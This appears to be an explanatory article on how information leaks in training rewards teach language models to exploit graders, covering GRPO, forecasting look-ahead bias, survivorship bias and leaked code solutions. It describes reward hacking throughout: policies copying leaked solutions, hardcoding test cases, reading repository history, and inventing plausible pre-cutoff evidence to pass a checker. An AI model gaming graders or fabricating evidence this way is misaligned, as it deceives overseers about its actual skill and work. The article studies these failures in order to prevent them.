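# Information leaks in training rewards and how they teach AI models to exploit their graders

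## Rewards, graders and what counts as a leak

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after first training the model to predict text. The score, or reward, usually comes from a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, runs code against tests, or uses another language model to grade the output.

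The training algorithm receives only the score. An attempt that solves the problem and an attempt that finds the answer in a stray file get the same score, so training strengthens both. Investment researchers have a similar problem when they backtest a trading strategy, which means running it on historical prices. The strategy can look very profitable because the test included information that no trader could have had at the time. A leak in a backtest produces a misleading number that a person may or may not act on, whereas in reinforcement learning the score directly changes the model.

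The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. The grader is whatever computes the reward (also called a "verifier" or "evaluator" in papers). A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at one task.

### One training step

Most openly released reasoning models are now trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the grader is an automatic check. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the method's name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 paired such checks with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

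A step begins with a task, say a mathematics question. The current policy answers it several times. Because the policy picks its words partly at random, the rollouts differ: some go wrong early, some finish correctly, and now and then one does something odd. The grader scores each rollout, in the simplest case with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GRPO then turns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of the $G$ rollouts into "advantages":

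$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage means that the rollout scored above the average for its task. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens (word fragments) of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with the next batch of tasks. In the original experiments, the batches came from about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts for each question.

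If two rollouts out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about 1.7 and each fail about −0.6. If only one rollout in 64 passes, its advantage is about 7.9. When a share $p$ of the group passes, each pass gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows as passes become rarer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. Some later variants drop the division partly for that reason. On a hard task where honest attempts nearly always fail, a single rollout that happens to pass by using a leak is therefore reinforced very strongly.

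The advantage is also relative, so if all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal. A shortcut is strongly reinforced when only some rollouts take it and they score higher than the rest. Once every rollout in a group takes the shortcut, that group doesn't reinforce it further.

Finally, in this form of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rewarded rollout contains forty lines of sound reasoning and one line that copies a leaked answer, all forty-one lines are reinforced, because the algorithm doesn't identify which line earned the reward. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong outputs.

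### Training reward and intended reward

The training reward is the score the grader gives. The intended reward is the score the designer would give if they knew everything the policy did. Most of the literature calls them the "proxy" and "true" reward. In ordinary training nobody can compute the intended reward at scale, so designers train on the grader's score instead.

Researchers can compute both the training reward and the intended reward in an artificial setting. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice examination for language models, and adds a hint to some of them. On hinted questions, a policy earns the training reward by choosing the hinted letter. The intended reward is always for the correct letter, so a policy that follows a wrong hint scores 1 on the training reward and 0 on the intended reward.

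An exploit is an output or action that earns training reward without earning the intended reward. Reward hacking is the learning of such behaviour. A policy can produce an exploit once by accident, but the tendency to repeat it comes from training updates. Reward hacking can also harm the intended skill. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2017 and 2022 showing that improvement on the training reward can lower the intended reward.

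Gupta and Joshi note that most work equates the intended reward with a correct final answer, and that this is a choice about what the designer wants. If the designer also wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps should earn nothing. Many disagreements about whether a behaviour counts as hacking are about which reward was intended, so evidence about the model can't settle them.

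### Leaks and legitimacy

The definition of a leak comes from data mining, where analysts fit models to past cases to predict new ones. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the quantity to predict) that "should not be legitimately available" to the modeller. Information is legitimate if it would be available when the model is put to use.

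*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a study that set out to predict which patients have hypertension. One of its inputs was whether the patient took drugs for hypertension. The data were accurate and the prediction worked well, but a doctor would not have that input for a new, undiagnosed patient, and if a patient already takes the drugs, the doctor already knows the diagnosis. Inspecting the data alone would not reveal this problem, because whether an input is legitimate depends on how the prediction will be used. Kapoor and Narayanan chose not to divide illegitimate inputs into subtypes because the judgement requires knowledge of the field and changes from problem to problem.

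A version of this rule applies in finance. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that two backtests can split the past into the same training and test years and still use different information at the moment of each trade. In the paper's clean reference, each decision uses only information available by the close of one day, and the trade takes place at the opening of the next. Keeping the years in order does not guarantee this, so someone also has to specify what information the strategy may use and when.

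Applying the definition to rewards requires three sets of information because training, unlike ordinary prediction, involves a grader, and the grader is itself a program that contains information.

- $P$ is what the policy has: the prompt, the files and tools within its reach, and everything that earlier training has left in its weights.
- $G$ is what the grader has: the answer key, the tests, the rubric, its own code.
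- $L$ is what the intended task allows: whatever the model would have in real use.

A leak is information that lies in $P$ but outside $L$ and that affects the reward the policy can earn. A forgotten file that has no bearing on the score is harmless and doesn't count as a leak. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) measures the size of a leak in forecasting tests by comparing the model's measured error with the error the same model would make using only legitimate information. A similar measure for rewards would be the difference between the reward a policy can earn with all of $P$ and the reward it could earn with only the part of $P$ inside $L$. Usually nobody can observe the second reward directly.

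$G$ normally contains things outside $L$, since an answer key is supposed to hold answers that the policy lacks. The problem arises when those answers enter $P$. A leak can also come from outside $G$. For example, a news article published after the date of a forecasting question is a leak even if the grader has no copy of it.

The hard part is specifying $L$. A research assistant can legitimately use a page found through web search, but using the same page in a closed-book exam would be cheating. A designer can't tell whether a training environment leaks until they have decided what the task allows.

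### A leak is not a grader's mistake

Suppose a model is asked to "write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers." The grader runs three tests and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass. The tests use the lists (3, 1, 2), (7) and (9, 4, 4, 1, 6), with expected medians of 2, 7 and 4. In real use, the model would have the instruction and its general knowledge of programming.

Suppose first that somebody left the reference solution in the working directory. The policy opens the file, copies the function and submits it. The solution leaked, but the grader is correct to pass the function because it works for every list. The rollout is still an exploit if the designer wanted to train the policy to write functions, because the update reinforces looking for a file.

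If the file is removed, the policy might write a function that sorts the list and returns the middle element. This is wrong for lists of even length. For example, the median of (1, 2, 3, 4) is 2.5, but the function returns 2 or 3. All three test lists have odd length, so the grader gives a reward of 1. This is a false positive, a wrong output that the grader accepts as right. It involves no leak, because the policy had access only to what the task allowed. There are too few tests to catch the error, so training will still reinforce the faulty function.

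A leak and weak tests can also combine. If the policy can read the test file, it can write a function that recognises the three lists and returns 2, 7 and 4. The function passes because the tests check only those lists. Either restricting access to the file or strengthening the tests would stop this exploit, whereas only the former would help in the first of the earlier cases and only the latter in the second.

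Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built both faults on purpose. For mathematics, one training environment disguised the correct answer as the problem's ID number, and another had a checker that accepted the correct answer or any negative number. For code, one put a solution in the prompt, and another rewarded any program containing the keyword "else". To detect exploitation of a leaked answer, they gave the model a wrong hint and checked whether it now failed. To detect exploitation of a faulty checker, they rescored the same response with the fault repaired. Changing $P$ in one test and the grader in the other is probably the most practical way to tell the two faults apart.

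*AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead separates flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, and concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. Its second category would include leaks, but also bugs that let an agent bypass a challenge without learning anything it should not know. Lists written for practical use tend to come closer to a distinction based on information. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), Zarov, Course and colleagues, who trained a model across 147 environments, list leaked references and solutions recoverable from the environment separately from lookup tables and constant answers in their list of reward hacks. A policy file for coding agents in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) also has separate prohibitions on copying solutions from a project's version history and on tampering with tests. The file's general criterion is whether the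 approach would work on unseen inputs or in a different evaluation environment. Because the criterion applies to the approach, copying the median function fails it even though the function itself would work anywhere, since other environments would have no file to copy.

Some exploits involve neither a leak nor a grader error, so even a complete list of leaks would miss them. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists small answer spaces as a source of reward hacking, alongside prompts that give away the answer. On true-or-false questions, for example, a policy can collect the reward half the time by guessing.

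### Four routes for a leak

Data-mining researchers have already named several ways that information can leak. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) notes that Kaufman and colleagues considered leaks through the examples as well as through the features that describe them. Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy includes training data that is later than the test data, biased selection of test cases, and features chosen using the test set. It understandably omits leaks of the scoring program's contents, since a regression model fitted to a table cannot open the file that scores it, whereas a coding agent sometimes can.

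Sorted by how the information arrives, leaks in training rewards fall into four kinds:

- Look-ahead bias brings information from a later date: the policy uses something that did not yet exist, or was not yet public, at the cutoff date, after which no information may inform the answer.
- Survivorship bias brings information through the selection of cases: somebody kept or dropped tasks according to their outcome, so that a task's presence in the set says something about its answer.
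- Backtest overfitting brings information through repeated scoring: after many trials on the same data, the strategy that comes out on top owes much of its score to luck or to quirks of that data.
- Grader-internal information comes from inside the grader: the policy has knowledge of the tests, the answer key, the code, the rubric or the grader's habits.

The same content can leak in more than one way. A corrected version of a faulty program may be in a later entry of the project's version history, which makes it information from after the cutoff date, or in the grader's folder as the reference solution, which makes it grader-internal. Deleting the later history does not remove the copy in the grader's folder.

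## Look-ahead bias: information from after the cutoff date

Look-ahead bias is the use of information from after the cutoff date. In finance, it can come from a misleading date in the data. Suppose a company's financial quarter ends on 31 March and it publishes its earnings in early May. A database may file those earnings under 31 March because the quarter ended then. A backtest that uses the database to buy shares on 1 April in every company with strong first-quarter earnings will show excellent returns, but no outside investor had those figures on 1 April.

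To avoid look-ahead bias, a test must use only figures published by the cutoff date, in the version available at that time. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of Enron, the energy company that in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many data repositories no longer hold the original values, so a strategy tested on the year 2000 with their data would rely on figures that nobody had in 2000.

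Developers who train language models to forecast have the same problem. They want to compute rewards immediately, so they use questions that have already resolved and give each one a cutoff date in the past. The answers are already public somewhere, but the model has to forecast as though they weren't.

### What an honest forecast can earn

Sarkar and Vafa give a formal condition for a language model free of look-ahead bias: its forecast errors must be unrelated to later shocks.

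To write this out, let $I_t$ stand for everything public by the cutoff date $t$, and let $y$ be 1 if the event later happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best forecast anyone could make from $I_t$ is $q = E[y \mid I_t]$, the probability of the event given that information. The shock $u = y - q$ is the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen. If $q$ is 0.6, the shock is 0.4 when the event happens and −0.6 when it doesn't. A policy submits a forecast $p$, which misses the best forecast by some error $e = p - q$. The condition is then

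$$E[e\,u] = 0$$

Over many questions, the policy's errors must be unrelated to the shocks. Even a bad forecaster can meet this condition, as long as its errors come from ignorance. A policy with later information violates it, because its forecasts are too high for the events that later happened. The error $e$ is measured from $q$, not from the outcome, because the distance from the outcome always contains the shock, even for an honest forecaster.

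Several of the systems below use the reward $1 - (p - y)^2$, or the same thing shifted by a constant. Suppose the best forecast is 0.6 and the event doesn't happen. A policy that honestly submits 0.6 earns 0.64. A policy that has seen the outcome submits 0 and earns 1. On average over many questions, the reward is

$$E[1 - (p-y)^2] = 1 - E[u^2] - E[e^2] + 2E[e\,u]$$

Without a leak, the last term is zero, so a policy can average at most $1 - E[u^2]$, which is 0.76 when $q$ is 0.6. A policy that has seen the outcome can set $e$ equal to $u$, which raises its average to 1. The score therefore directly rewards the correlation that the condition rules out. The scoring rule is "proper", meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting its true belief, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because a policy that has read the result believes it.

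GRPO turns the difference into a strong training signal. Suppose that seven of eight rollouts submit 0.6 and one comes across the outcome and submits 0. The mean reward is 0.685 and the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the leaked rollout gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest one gets about −0.4. The update therefore discourages the honest forecasts and reinforces whatever search query turned up the answer. A rollout that submitted 0 as a wild guess would get the same advantage on this question, but guessing earns less in the long run, because a policy that always submits 1 on questions like this averages 0.6, while using the leak earns a high reward every time.

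The average gain from knowing the outcome is $q(1-q)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $q$ is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when $q$ is 0.1 or 0.9. A leak therefore helps most on uncertain questions, which developers prefer for training because easy ones teach little.

### Facts the model already contains

The outcome may be in the model's weights before training starts. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked Qwen3-30B, an open model, to rank five energy companies by their stock returns over the six months after 1 December 2019, using only information from before that date. The untrained model listed closing prices for all five companies dated 29 May 2020 and used them in its reasoning.

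Zhang and Stadie treat this as knowledge of the actual prices, but the prices the model cited would put Chevron's return last among the five, and Chevron came first. In another of their examples, the model cited a nonexistent later contract for a basketball player. A model can evidently break the rule about dates without having any real information from the future. A count of late-dated claims therefore measures how often a model refers to the period after the cutoff, not how much information about the outcome gets into its forecast.

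The standard protection is to use only events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish these dates as guidance for users and don't guarantee them. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues concede that this may have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. They recommend using the release date as a strict upper bound on the cutoff, because a released model's weights normally stay fixed.

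*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with prediction dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and states that every event resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. But *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Qwen3 has no official cutoff date and that the models give inconsistent answers when asked, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Zhang and Stadie put the cutoff of Qwen3-30B at about March 2025. If Qwen3-32B has a similar cutoff, its pretraining data could have covered most of the events in that training set.

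Chandak and colleagues used a cautious cutoff date of April 2025, when the Qwen3 weights came out. They tested their model only on events from May to August 2025, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. Their training questions concern events before April 2025, so some of the training rewards may have been for remembering outcomes rather than predicting them.

Training itself can also put outcomes into the model's weights. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, showed their model each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass the model "learns the future". Even a single pass can leak outcomes if the questions are out of order. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained on who won an election and then asked who will win the primaries.

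### Search results and rewritten pages

A forecaster needs recent news, so most systems supply some. Search engines let a user restrict results to a date range, but Paleka and colleagues found this unreliable because sites update pages without changing the publication date, sidebars and comments show present-day material next to an old article, and the engine often can't determine when a page first appeared. When they searched for "Nihon Hidankyo" with results limited to January to September 2024, they got a page dated 14 January 2024 that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which wasn't announced until October.

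The ranking of search results can also leak later information, even if every page is dated correctly. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the date had no strong political meaning until January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Paleka and colleagues consider these likely but unproven cases of leakage. If they are right, checking each document against the cutoff can't solve the problem, because the leak comes from which documents the engine picked. They suggest using simple keyword matching or older ranking models, though this would make the search worse.

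Zhang and Stadie added search results, with a hard date limit, to the prompts of two untrained models on three tasks. The share of late-dated claims rose in four of the six model-task combinations. When Qwen3-30B predicted athletes' salaries, the share rose from 8.1% to 18.2%, and its accuracy score rose from 0.607 to 0.751. When it ranked stocks, the share rose from 5.4% to 9.8%, but its score didn't improve. Presumably a page that states a player's contract is much more useful than a stray financial figure from the following year.

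The cleanest remedy for pages that change over time is to serve an old version. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, built a tool that returns a Wikipedia article as it stood on or before the simulated forecast date. The tool makes training slower and more expensive, and few other sites keep a public record of every revision.

### How forecasters in training keep the outcome out

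Some developers make the leak impossible by asking about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs training on a daily cycle. At 20:00 the system poses a batch of yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day. The policy searches the web and submits a probability, and the system stores the rollout without a reward. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the policy. The system needs no filter, because neither the weights nor the web contains the result when the policy makes its forecast.

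Waiting for outcomes slows training. The policy gets one round of training a day, on questions with a horizon of about a day, and a forecast about next year would take a year to score. Over five days, the system also failed to find an answer on schedule for about 36% of questions. It discards those, which risks survivorship bias because only questions that resolved on schedule are kept.

Levy's main experiments avoided outcomes in a different way, by using questions that were still open and comparing the policy's forecast with the current price on Polymarket, a prediction market, to compute the reward. The outcome of an open question can't leak, but the market price is public, and a web summary that quotes it would give the policy its target. FutureWorld doesn't block prediction markets either, but there the price is legitimate evidence because anyone could have read it at the time and the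 reward depends on the event itself.

Developers who train on resolved questions to avoid waiting for outcomes have to reconstruct what was known before each question resolved. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news articles instead of search engines. The snapshots do not change after the archive collects them, and the system retrieves nothing from the month before a question resolves. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues excluded articles with missing or ambiguous timestamps. They also kept the model that determines outcomes separate from the policy, so that the policy cannot read later sources but the outcome model can.

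Researchers in this area repeatedly report stricter leak checks for test questions than for training questions, and the earlier system from 2025 is an example. For 10,000 training questions, Turtel and colleagues supplied their policy with news headlines from before a randomly chosen prediction date. Because the news service might have misdated some headlines, they had a second model, OpenAI's o3, look for any that revealed later information, but they describe this check only for the 1,265 test questions. Chandak and colleagues likewise reviewed resolution dates by hand for their evaluation questions but judged further checks too costly for the training set. Checking test questions more strictly makes sense for preventing inflated scores, but the training set needs the stricter filter if the concern is what the policy learns.

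### Does a forecaster learn to look for the answer?

Headlines pasted into a prompt leave the policy nothing to search for. The risk changes once it writes its own queries, because training can then reinforce the queries that find outcomes. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained such a policy on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions with the reward $1 - (p-y)^2$. They put three layers of filtering between the web and the policy:

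- A blocklist excludes prediction-market sites and their known mirrors.
- A date filter drops results published after the cutoff and deletes individual lines that contain later facts.
- Another language model, Claude Haiku, reads each remaining result alongside the question and the cutoff date, and decides whether to keep it. This is meant to catch undated pages and indirect hints.

Afifi and colleagues used labelled examples to test five models for the last job. Haiku made no mistakes, and the others erred by throwing out valid evidence. The researchers also cut financial data off at the cutoff date, served Wikipedia by revision date, and used only questions that resolved after the base model's release.

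During training, search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as discipline, with the policy repeating fewer searches after an empty or filtered result and reasoning more from the information it already has. At the least, one would expect a policy that was learning to search for outcomes to make more attempts.

The policy may also have searched less because it was learning to finish within the limit of ten turns. Failing to submit a forecast earned a reward of 0.55, while submitting a forecast of 0.5 on any question earned 0.75, so the reward favored ending the search in time to submit. Over the same training, the share of rollouts with a submitted forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

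The environment also notifies the policy when the filter blocks something. In one example, the trained policy tried to open a Wikipedia article and learned from an error message that the leak filter had rejected the page. It later tried a different page in case "the leak filter allows it this time". Its reasoning also included a reminder to avoid outcome words in its queries, so nothing suggests that it was trying to get around the filter. But these messages give a policy feedback on what passes the filter, and any outcome that passes earns the full reward.

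A filter also has to work far more often in training than in a test. The run had about 17,000 rollouts (33 steps of 64 questions, with eight rollouts per question). With 2.25 to 3.8 search attempts per rollout, that is roughly 38,000 to 64,000 searches. If one search in a thousand returned the outcome, several dozen rollouts would receive it.

To test whether an open date leak teaches a forecaster to search for outcomes, researchers could train two copies of a policy, one with the date filter and one without, and compare their queries. None of these forecasting studies reports such an experiment. Afifi and colleagues varied whether the policy could see the market price and whether it could search, but they report no run with the leak filter off. The claim that the leak teaches this behavior therefore rests on reasoning from how the reward is calculated and on evidence from other kinds of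 task.

The nearest comparison comes from Chandak and colleagues, who had a language model write forecasting questions from news articles that already reported the outcome. Some of the questions gave away the answer in their wording. Training on the unedited questions made a policy worse at forecasting, but training improved forecasting once they removed the leaks. They suggest that the first policy may have learned shortcuts, though they didn't examine its reasoning to confirm this. The result shows that rewards contaminated with later information can damage the intended skill. The experiment didn't test searching for answers, because the leaked answers were already in the prompt.

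### Training a policy to respect the date

Zhang and Stadie's TEMPO instead leaves the later knowledge in the model and trains the policy not to use it. They argue that deleting the knowledge wouldn't work well because the same fact can be legitimate to use for one cutoff date and a leak for an earlier one.

The policy must write a list of factual claims with a source date for each, then its reasoning, then a prediction. Another language model checks whether each date is plausible. Annual results, for instance, can't come from before the end of the financial year. The checker corrects implausible dates, and any claim dated after the cutoff counts as leaked. TEMPO then looks at all 12 rollouts for the question. If even one contains a leaked claim, the whole group is scored on leakage alone, with a main reward of

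$$r = e^{-0.5n}$$

for a rollout with $n$ leaked claims. A clean rollout earns 1, one leaked claim reduces that to 0.61, and two reduce it to 0.37. Only when all 12 are clean does the reward depend on the accuracy of the prediction. Zhang and Stadie chose this strict separation because, in a weighted sum of the two goals, differences in accuracy can drown out the penalty for leaks.

The share of claims that leaked fell from 2–13% with instructions alone to 0.6–3.7% after training. The checker also flagged 0.0–0.7% of claims on questions whose answers came too late for the models to know, so that much is probably noise. TimeSPEC, an existing method that checks a finished answer and has the model rewrite it, did slightly better on this measure in five of six comparisons, but it needs several model calls and web searches for every question.

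Within 50 training steps under the first version of the reward, the policy was inventing vague, safe-sounding evidence with dates before the cutoff, which is very close to misstating dates. The share of its evidence that it used in its reasoning fell from 88% to 53%. Zhang and Stadie responded by rewarding policies for citing their evidence, listing enough of it and reasoning at sufficient length, and these fixes held up in the final runs.

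Those additions make the evidence look better without verifying it. The checker still tests only whether a date is plausible, and it counts a claim with no date as clean. In one example from the final system, the trained policy predicted a salary of $6 million for the basketball player Patty Mills, citing a scoring average of 8.3 points per game. Mills had averaged 10.8, and his actual contract, signed eight days after the cutoff, averaged $6.04 million a year. Zhang and Stadie attribute the prediction to knowledge from before the cutoff, but it is equally consistent with a policy that memorized the contract and gave plausible-sounding reasons.

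The same doubt applies to the averages. On stock ranking, where random ordering scores 0.5, the trained Qwen3-30B scored 0.625 on the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The untrained model scored 0.476 on stock questions from 2026, which it couldn't have known about. Zhang and Stadie interpret the gap as confirming genuine prediction, but the two sets of questions differ in period as well as in what the model could remember. TEMPO checks the citations rather than the forecast, which is what the orthogonality condition applies to. Once all the citations are clean, the reward depends on accuracy on events whose outcomes may still be in the weights, and a policy can earn it by recalling those outcomes without citing them. Statistical tests for look-ahead bias would be a better check because they examine the forecasts.

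### Repository history

Code repositories combine these difficulties. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to software, stores a project's history as a series of recorded sets of changes called commits. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent gets a real bug report and must fix the bug in a copy of the project from before the repair. If that copy still contains commits from after the cutoff date, the agent can use one command to print the repair, which is the answer to the task.

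The problem of future commits in SWE-bench became known in 2025. SWE-bench is a benchmark for testing models, so the finding did not involve a training reward.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, observed a related problem while training 27-billion-parameter models on coding, terminal and office tasks. They write that models exploited exposed solutions "during training and evaluation". Their example of a model retrieving fixes from Git history comes from SWE-bench Verified, which they use for evaluation, so it doesn't show that training rewarded the model for reading the history. Their evidence from training is a similar leak in CodeWorld, a set of tasks in which the model has to write a feature that the finished project already contains. Copies of the finished code had survived in build folders, package archives and caches.

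In one early run, the policy recovered such code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward, so rollouts that used a leaked copy were about five times as likely to earn a reward as the others. The tasks were also hard, and about 83% of them had no success in eight attempts during the initial screening. Group-relative training reinforces a leak most strongly under these conditions. A leak can raise a coding agent's score from 0 to 1, whereas a forecaster that learns the outcome might improve from an average of 0.76 to 1.

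Zhang and colleagues don't report how the rate changed over the run, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from training and how much the starting model already had. The figures do show that the algorithm was reinforcing the behaviour on a large scale. The team removed the leaks it had identified and protected the test files against tampering.

Developers can delete only the commits made after the cutoff date. This is better than blocking Git, because programmers legitimately read old commits to find out why code looks the way it does.

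## Survivorship bias: information carried by which cases were kept

A developer can delete every document from after the cutoff date and still have survivorship bias in the training data, because somebody selected the cases by their outcome.

Mutual funds are the standard example in finance. Companies close some funds and merge others, and *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) notes that funds tend to disappear because they performed poorly. Many commercial databases list only the funds that still exist, so averages from these databases leave out many of the worst results.

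Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, measured the bias using monthly data on all known diversified US share funds from 1962 to 1995. Of the 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared, and these had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. Leaving them out raised the average annual return by 0.07% in one-year samples and by about 1% in samples longer than 15 years. The bias grows with sample length because companies seem to judge a fund on several years of returns, so each earlier year in a sample has counted towards several decisions about closing the fund, and the last year towards only one.

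Survivorship can also create a pattern where none exists. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that it can make past returns appear to predict future ones. Suppose that no manager has any skill. Half the funds are cautious and always match the market. The other half gamble, and each year they beat the market by 20 points or trail it by 20, with equal chances. If funds close after any year in which they trail the market, the only gamblers left after two years are those that beat it both times. In a database of survivors, every fund that beat the market in the first year did so again in the second, which looks like skill. With the closed funds included, the first-year winners matched the market on average in the second year.

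Survivorship bias can also have the opposite effect. Carhart and colleagues found that keeping only surviving funds weakened the evidence in their data that good performance persists. If companies judge funds on several years together, a fund that starts badly survives only if it recovers, so the sample contains too many early losers that later did well.

Every return in a database of survivors may be accurate and correctly dated. A filter that checked the records one by one against a cutoff date would pass them all. The later information is in the selection: if a fund appears in the 1970 data, it was still operating in 1995. To write this out, let $x$ be the contents of a record, $y$ the outcome to predict, and $S = 1$ mean that somebody kept the case. The selection distorts the data if

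$$P(y \mid x, S = 1) \neq P(y \mid x)$$

A model learns the left-hand side in training but encounters the right-hand side in real use. Repairing the data means recovering the missing cases or changing the rule for keeping them, and correcting dates doesn't help.

### Questions that had to resolve

Developers who train forecasters only on resolved questions select cases by outcome, which causes a problem Paleka and colleagues call logical leakage. They give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A dataset assembled in 2025 could include this question only if the answer was no, because nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. A forecaster could therefore infer the answer from the dataset's date, without any information about the Queen's health.

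When a dataset keeps only questions that have already resolved, a question with a later deadline can reveal its own answer. One question in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues asks whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036. This question can resolve early only if the answer is yes. The dataset contains only questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, so the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset consisted of questions that had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

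The forecaster can use this leak in a test only if it realises that it is being asked about the past, but training can teach it to use the leak without realising this. Suppose a training set contains many questions about whether something will happen before 2036, and a well-informed forecaster would give each event a probability of 0.3. All the questions in the set resolved before the deadline, so all the answers are yes. With the reward $1 - (p - y)^2$, an honest forecast of 0.3 gets 0.51 and a forecast of 0.95 gets almost 1. GRPO would keep reinforcing high forecasts until the policy answered yes to anything with a distant deadline. In real use, only 30% of these events would happen, so a forecast of 0.95 would get an average reward of about 0.37, against 0.79 for the honest forecast.

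That is a prediction from the reward formula. Paleka and colleagues found the leak in datasets for testing forecasters, but didn't show a policy learning the habit. The habit would be easy to learn, though, because the cue is in the question's wording and the policy doesn't have to search for it. For the same reason, even a perfect date filter on search results wouldn't remove this leak.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the evaluation. In practice, this means selecting questions by deadline. A question with a deadline in December 2023 stays in the set however it resolved, and the question about Sudan stays out until 2036 even though its answer is known. Questions are already scarce, and this rule leaves fewer of them.

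Selecting questions by deadline doesn't help if some cases were filtered out before anyone wrote the questions. Several teams generate questions from news reports, and reporters write mostly about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues compare this to survivorship bias in finance. If a company shuts down in early 2025, newspapers soon stop writing about it, so a question about its revenue in the third quarter is unlikely to appear in the dataset. The question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero.

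Dai and colleagues tried to balance their news-based dataset by adding slightly altered questions that resolve the opposite way. Weak classifiers still scored over 80% on the yes-or-no questions by using shortcuts in them. Many of the questions were also too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues estimate that this is true of over 90% of the dataset, though they concede that the judgement is subjective.

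### Attempts that had to pass

Developers also select the attempts that a model learns from. Before reinforcement learning, they often use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. For reasoning tasks, the examples are usually complete attempts, or traces, by a stronger model, and training on them is called distillation. Developers commonly filter the traces by running the grader on them and keeping those that pass. A trace's presence in the final set therefore shows that the grader accepted it, and the model being trained learns to imitate whatever the grader accepts.

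Suppose that a share $h$ of the attempts are exploits that always pass, and that honest attempts pass with probability $p$. The share of exploits among the kept traces is then

$$\frac{h}{h + (1-h)\,p}$$

If 1% of attempts are exploits and honest attempts pass 30% of the time, exploits make up about 3% of the kept traces. If honest attempts pass only 2% of the time, exploits make up about a third. The teacher model cheats equally often in both cases, but on the harder tasks the filter removes nearly all the honest attempts and keeps the exploits.

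In expert iteration, developers repeat this process, training a model on its passing attempts and then collecting new ones. Each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by $1/p$, where $p$ is the model's honest pass rate. If the model reproduces the mix it was trained on and $p$ stays at 30%, the share of exploits rises from 1% to 3%, 10%, 27% and 55% over four rounds. If $p$ stays at 2%, the share reaches 96% after two rounds. The share grows more slowly if the model gets better at the task, because $p$ rises.

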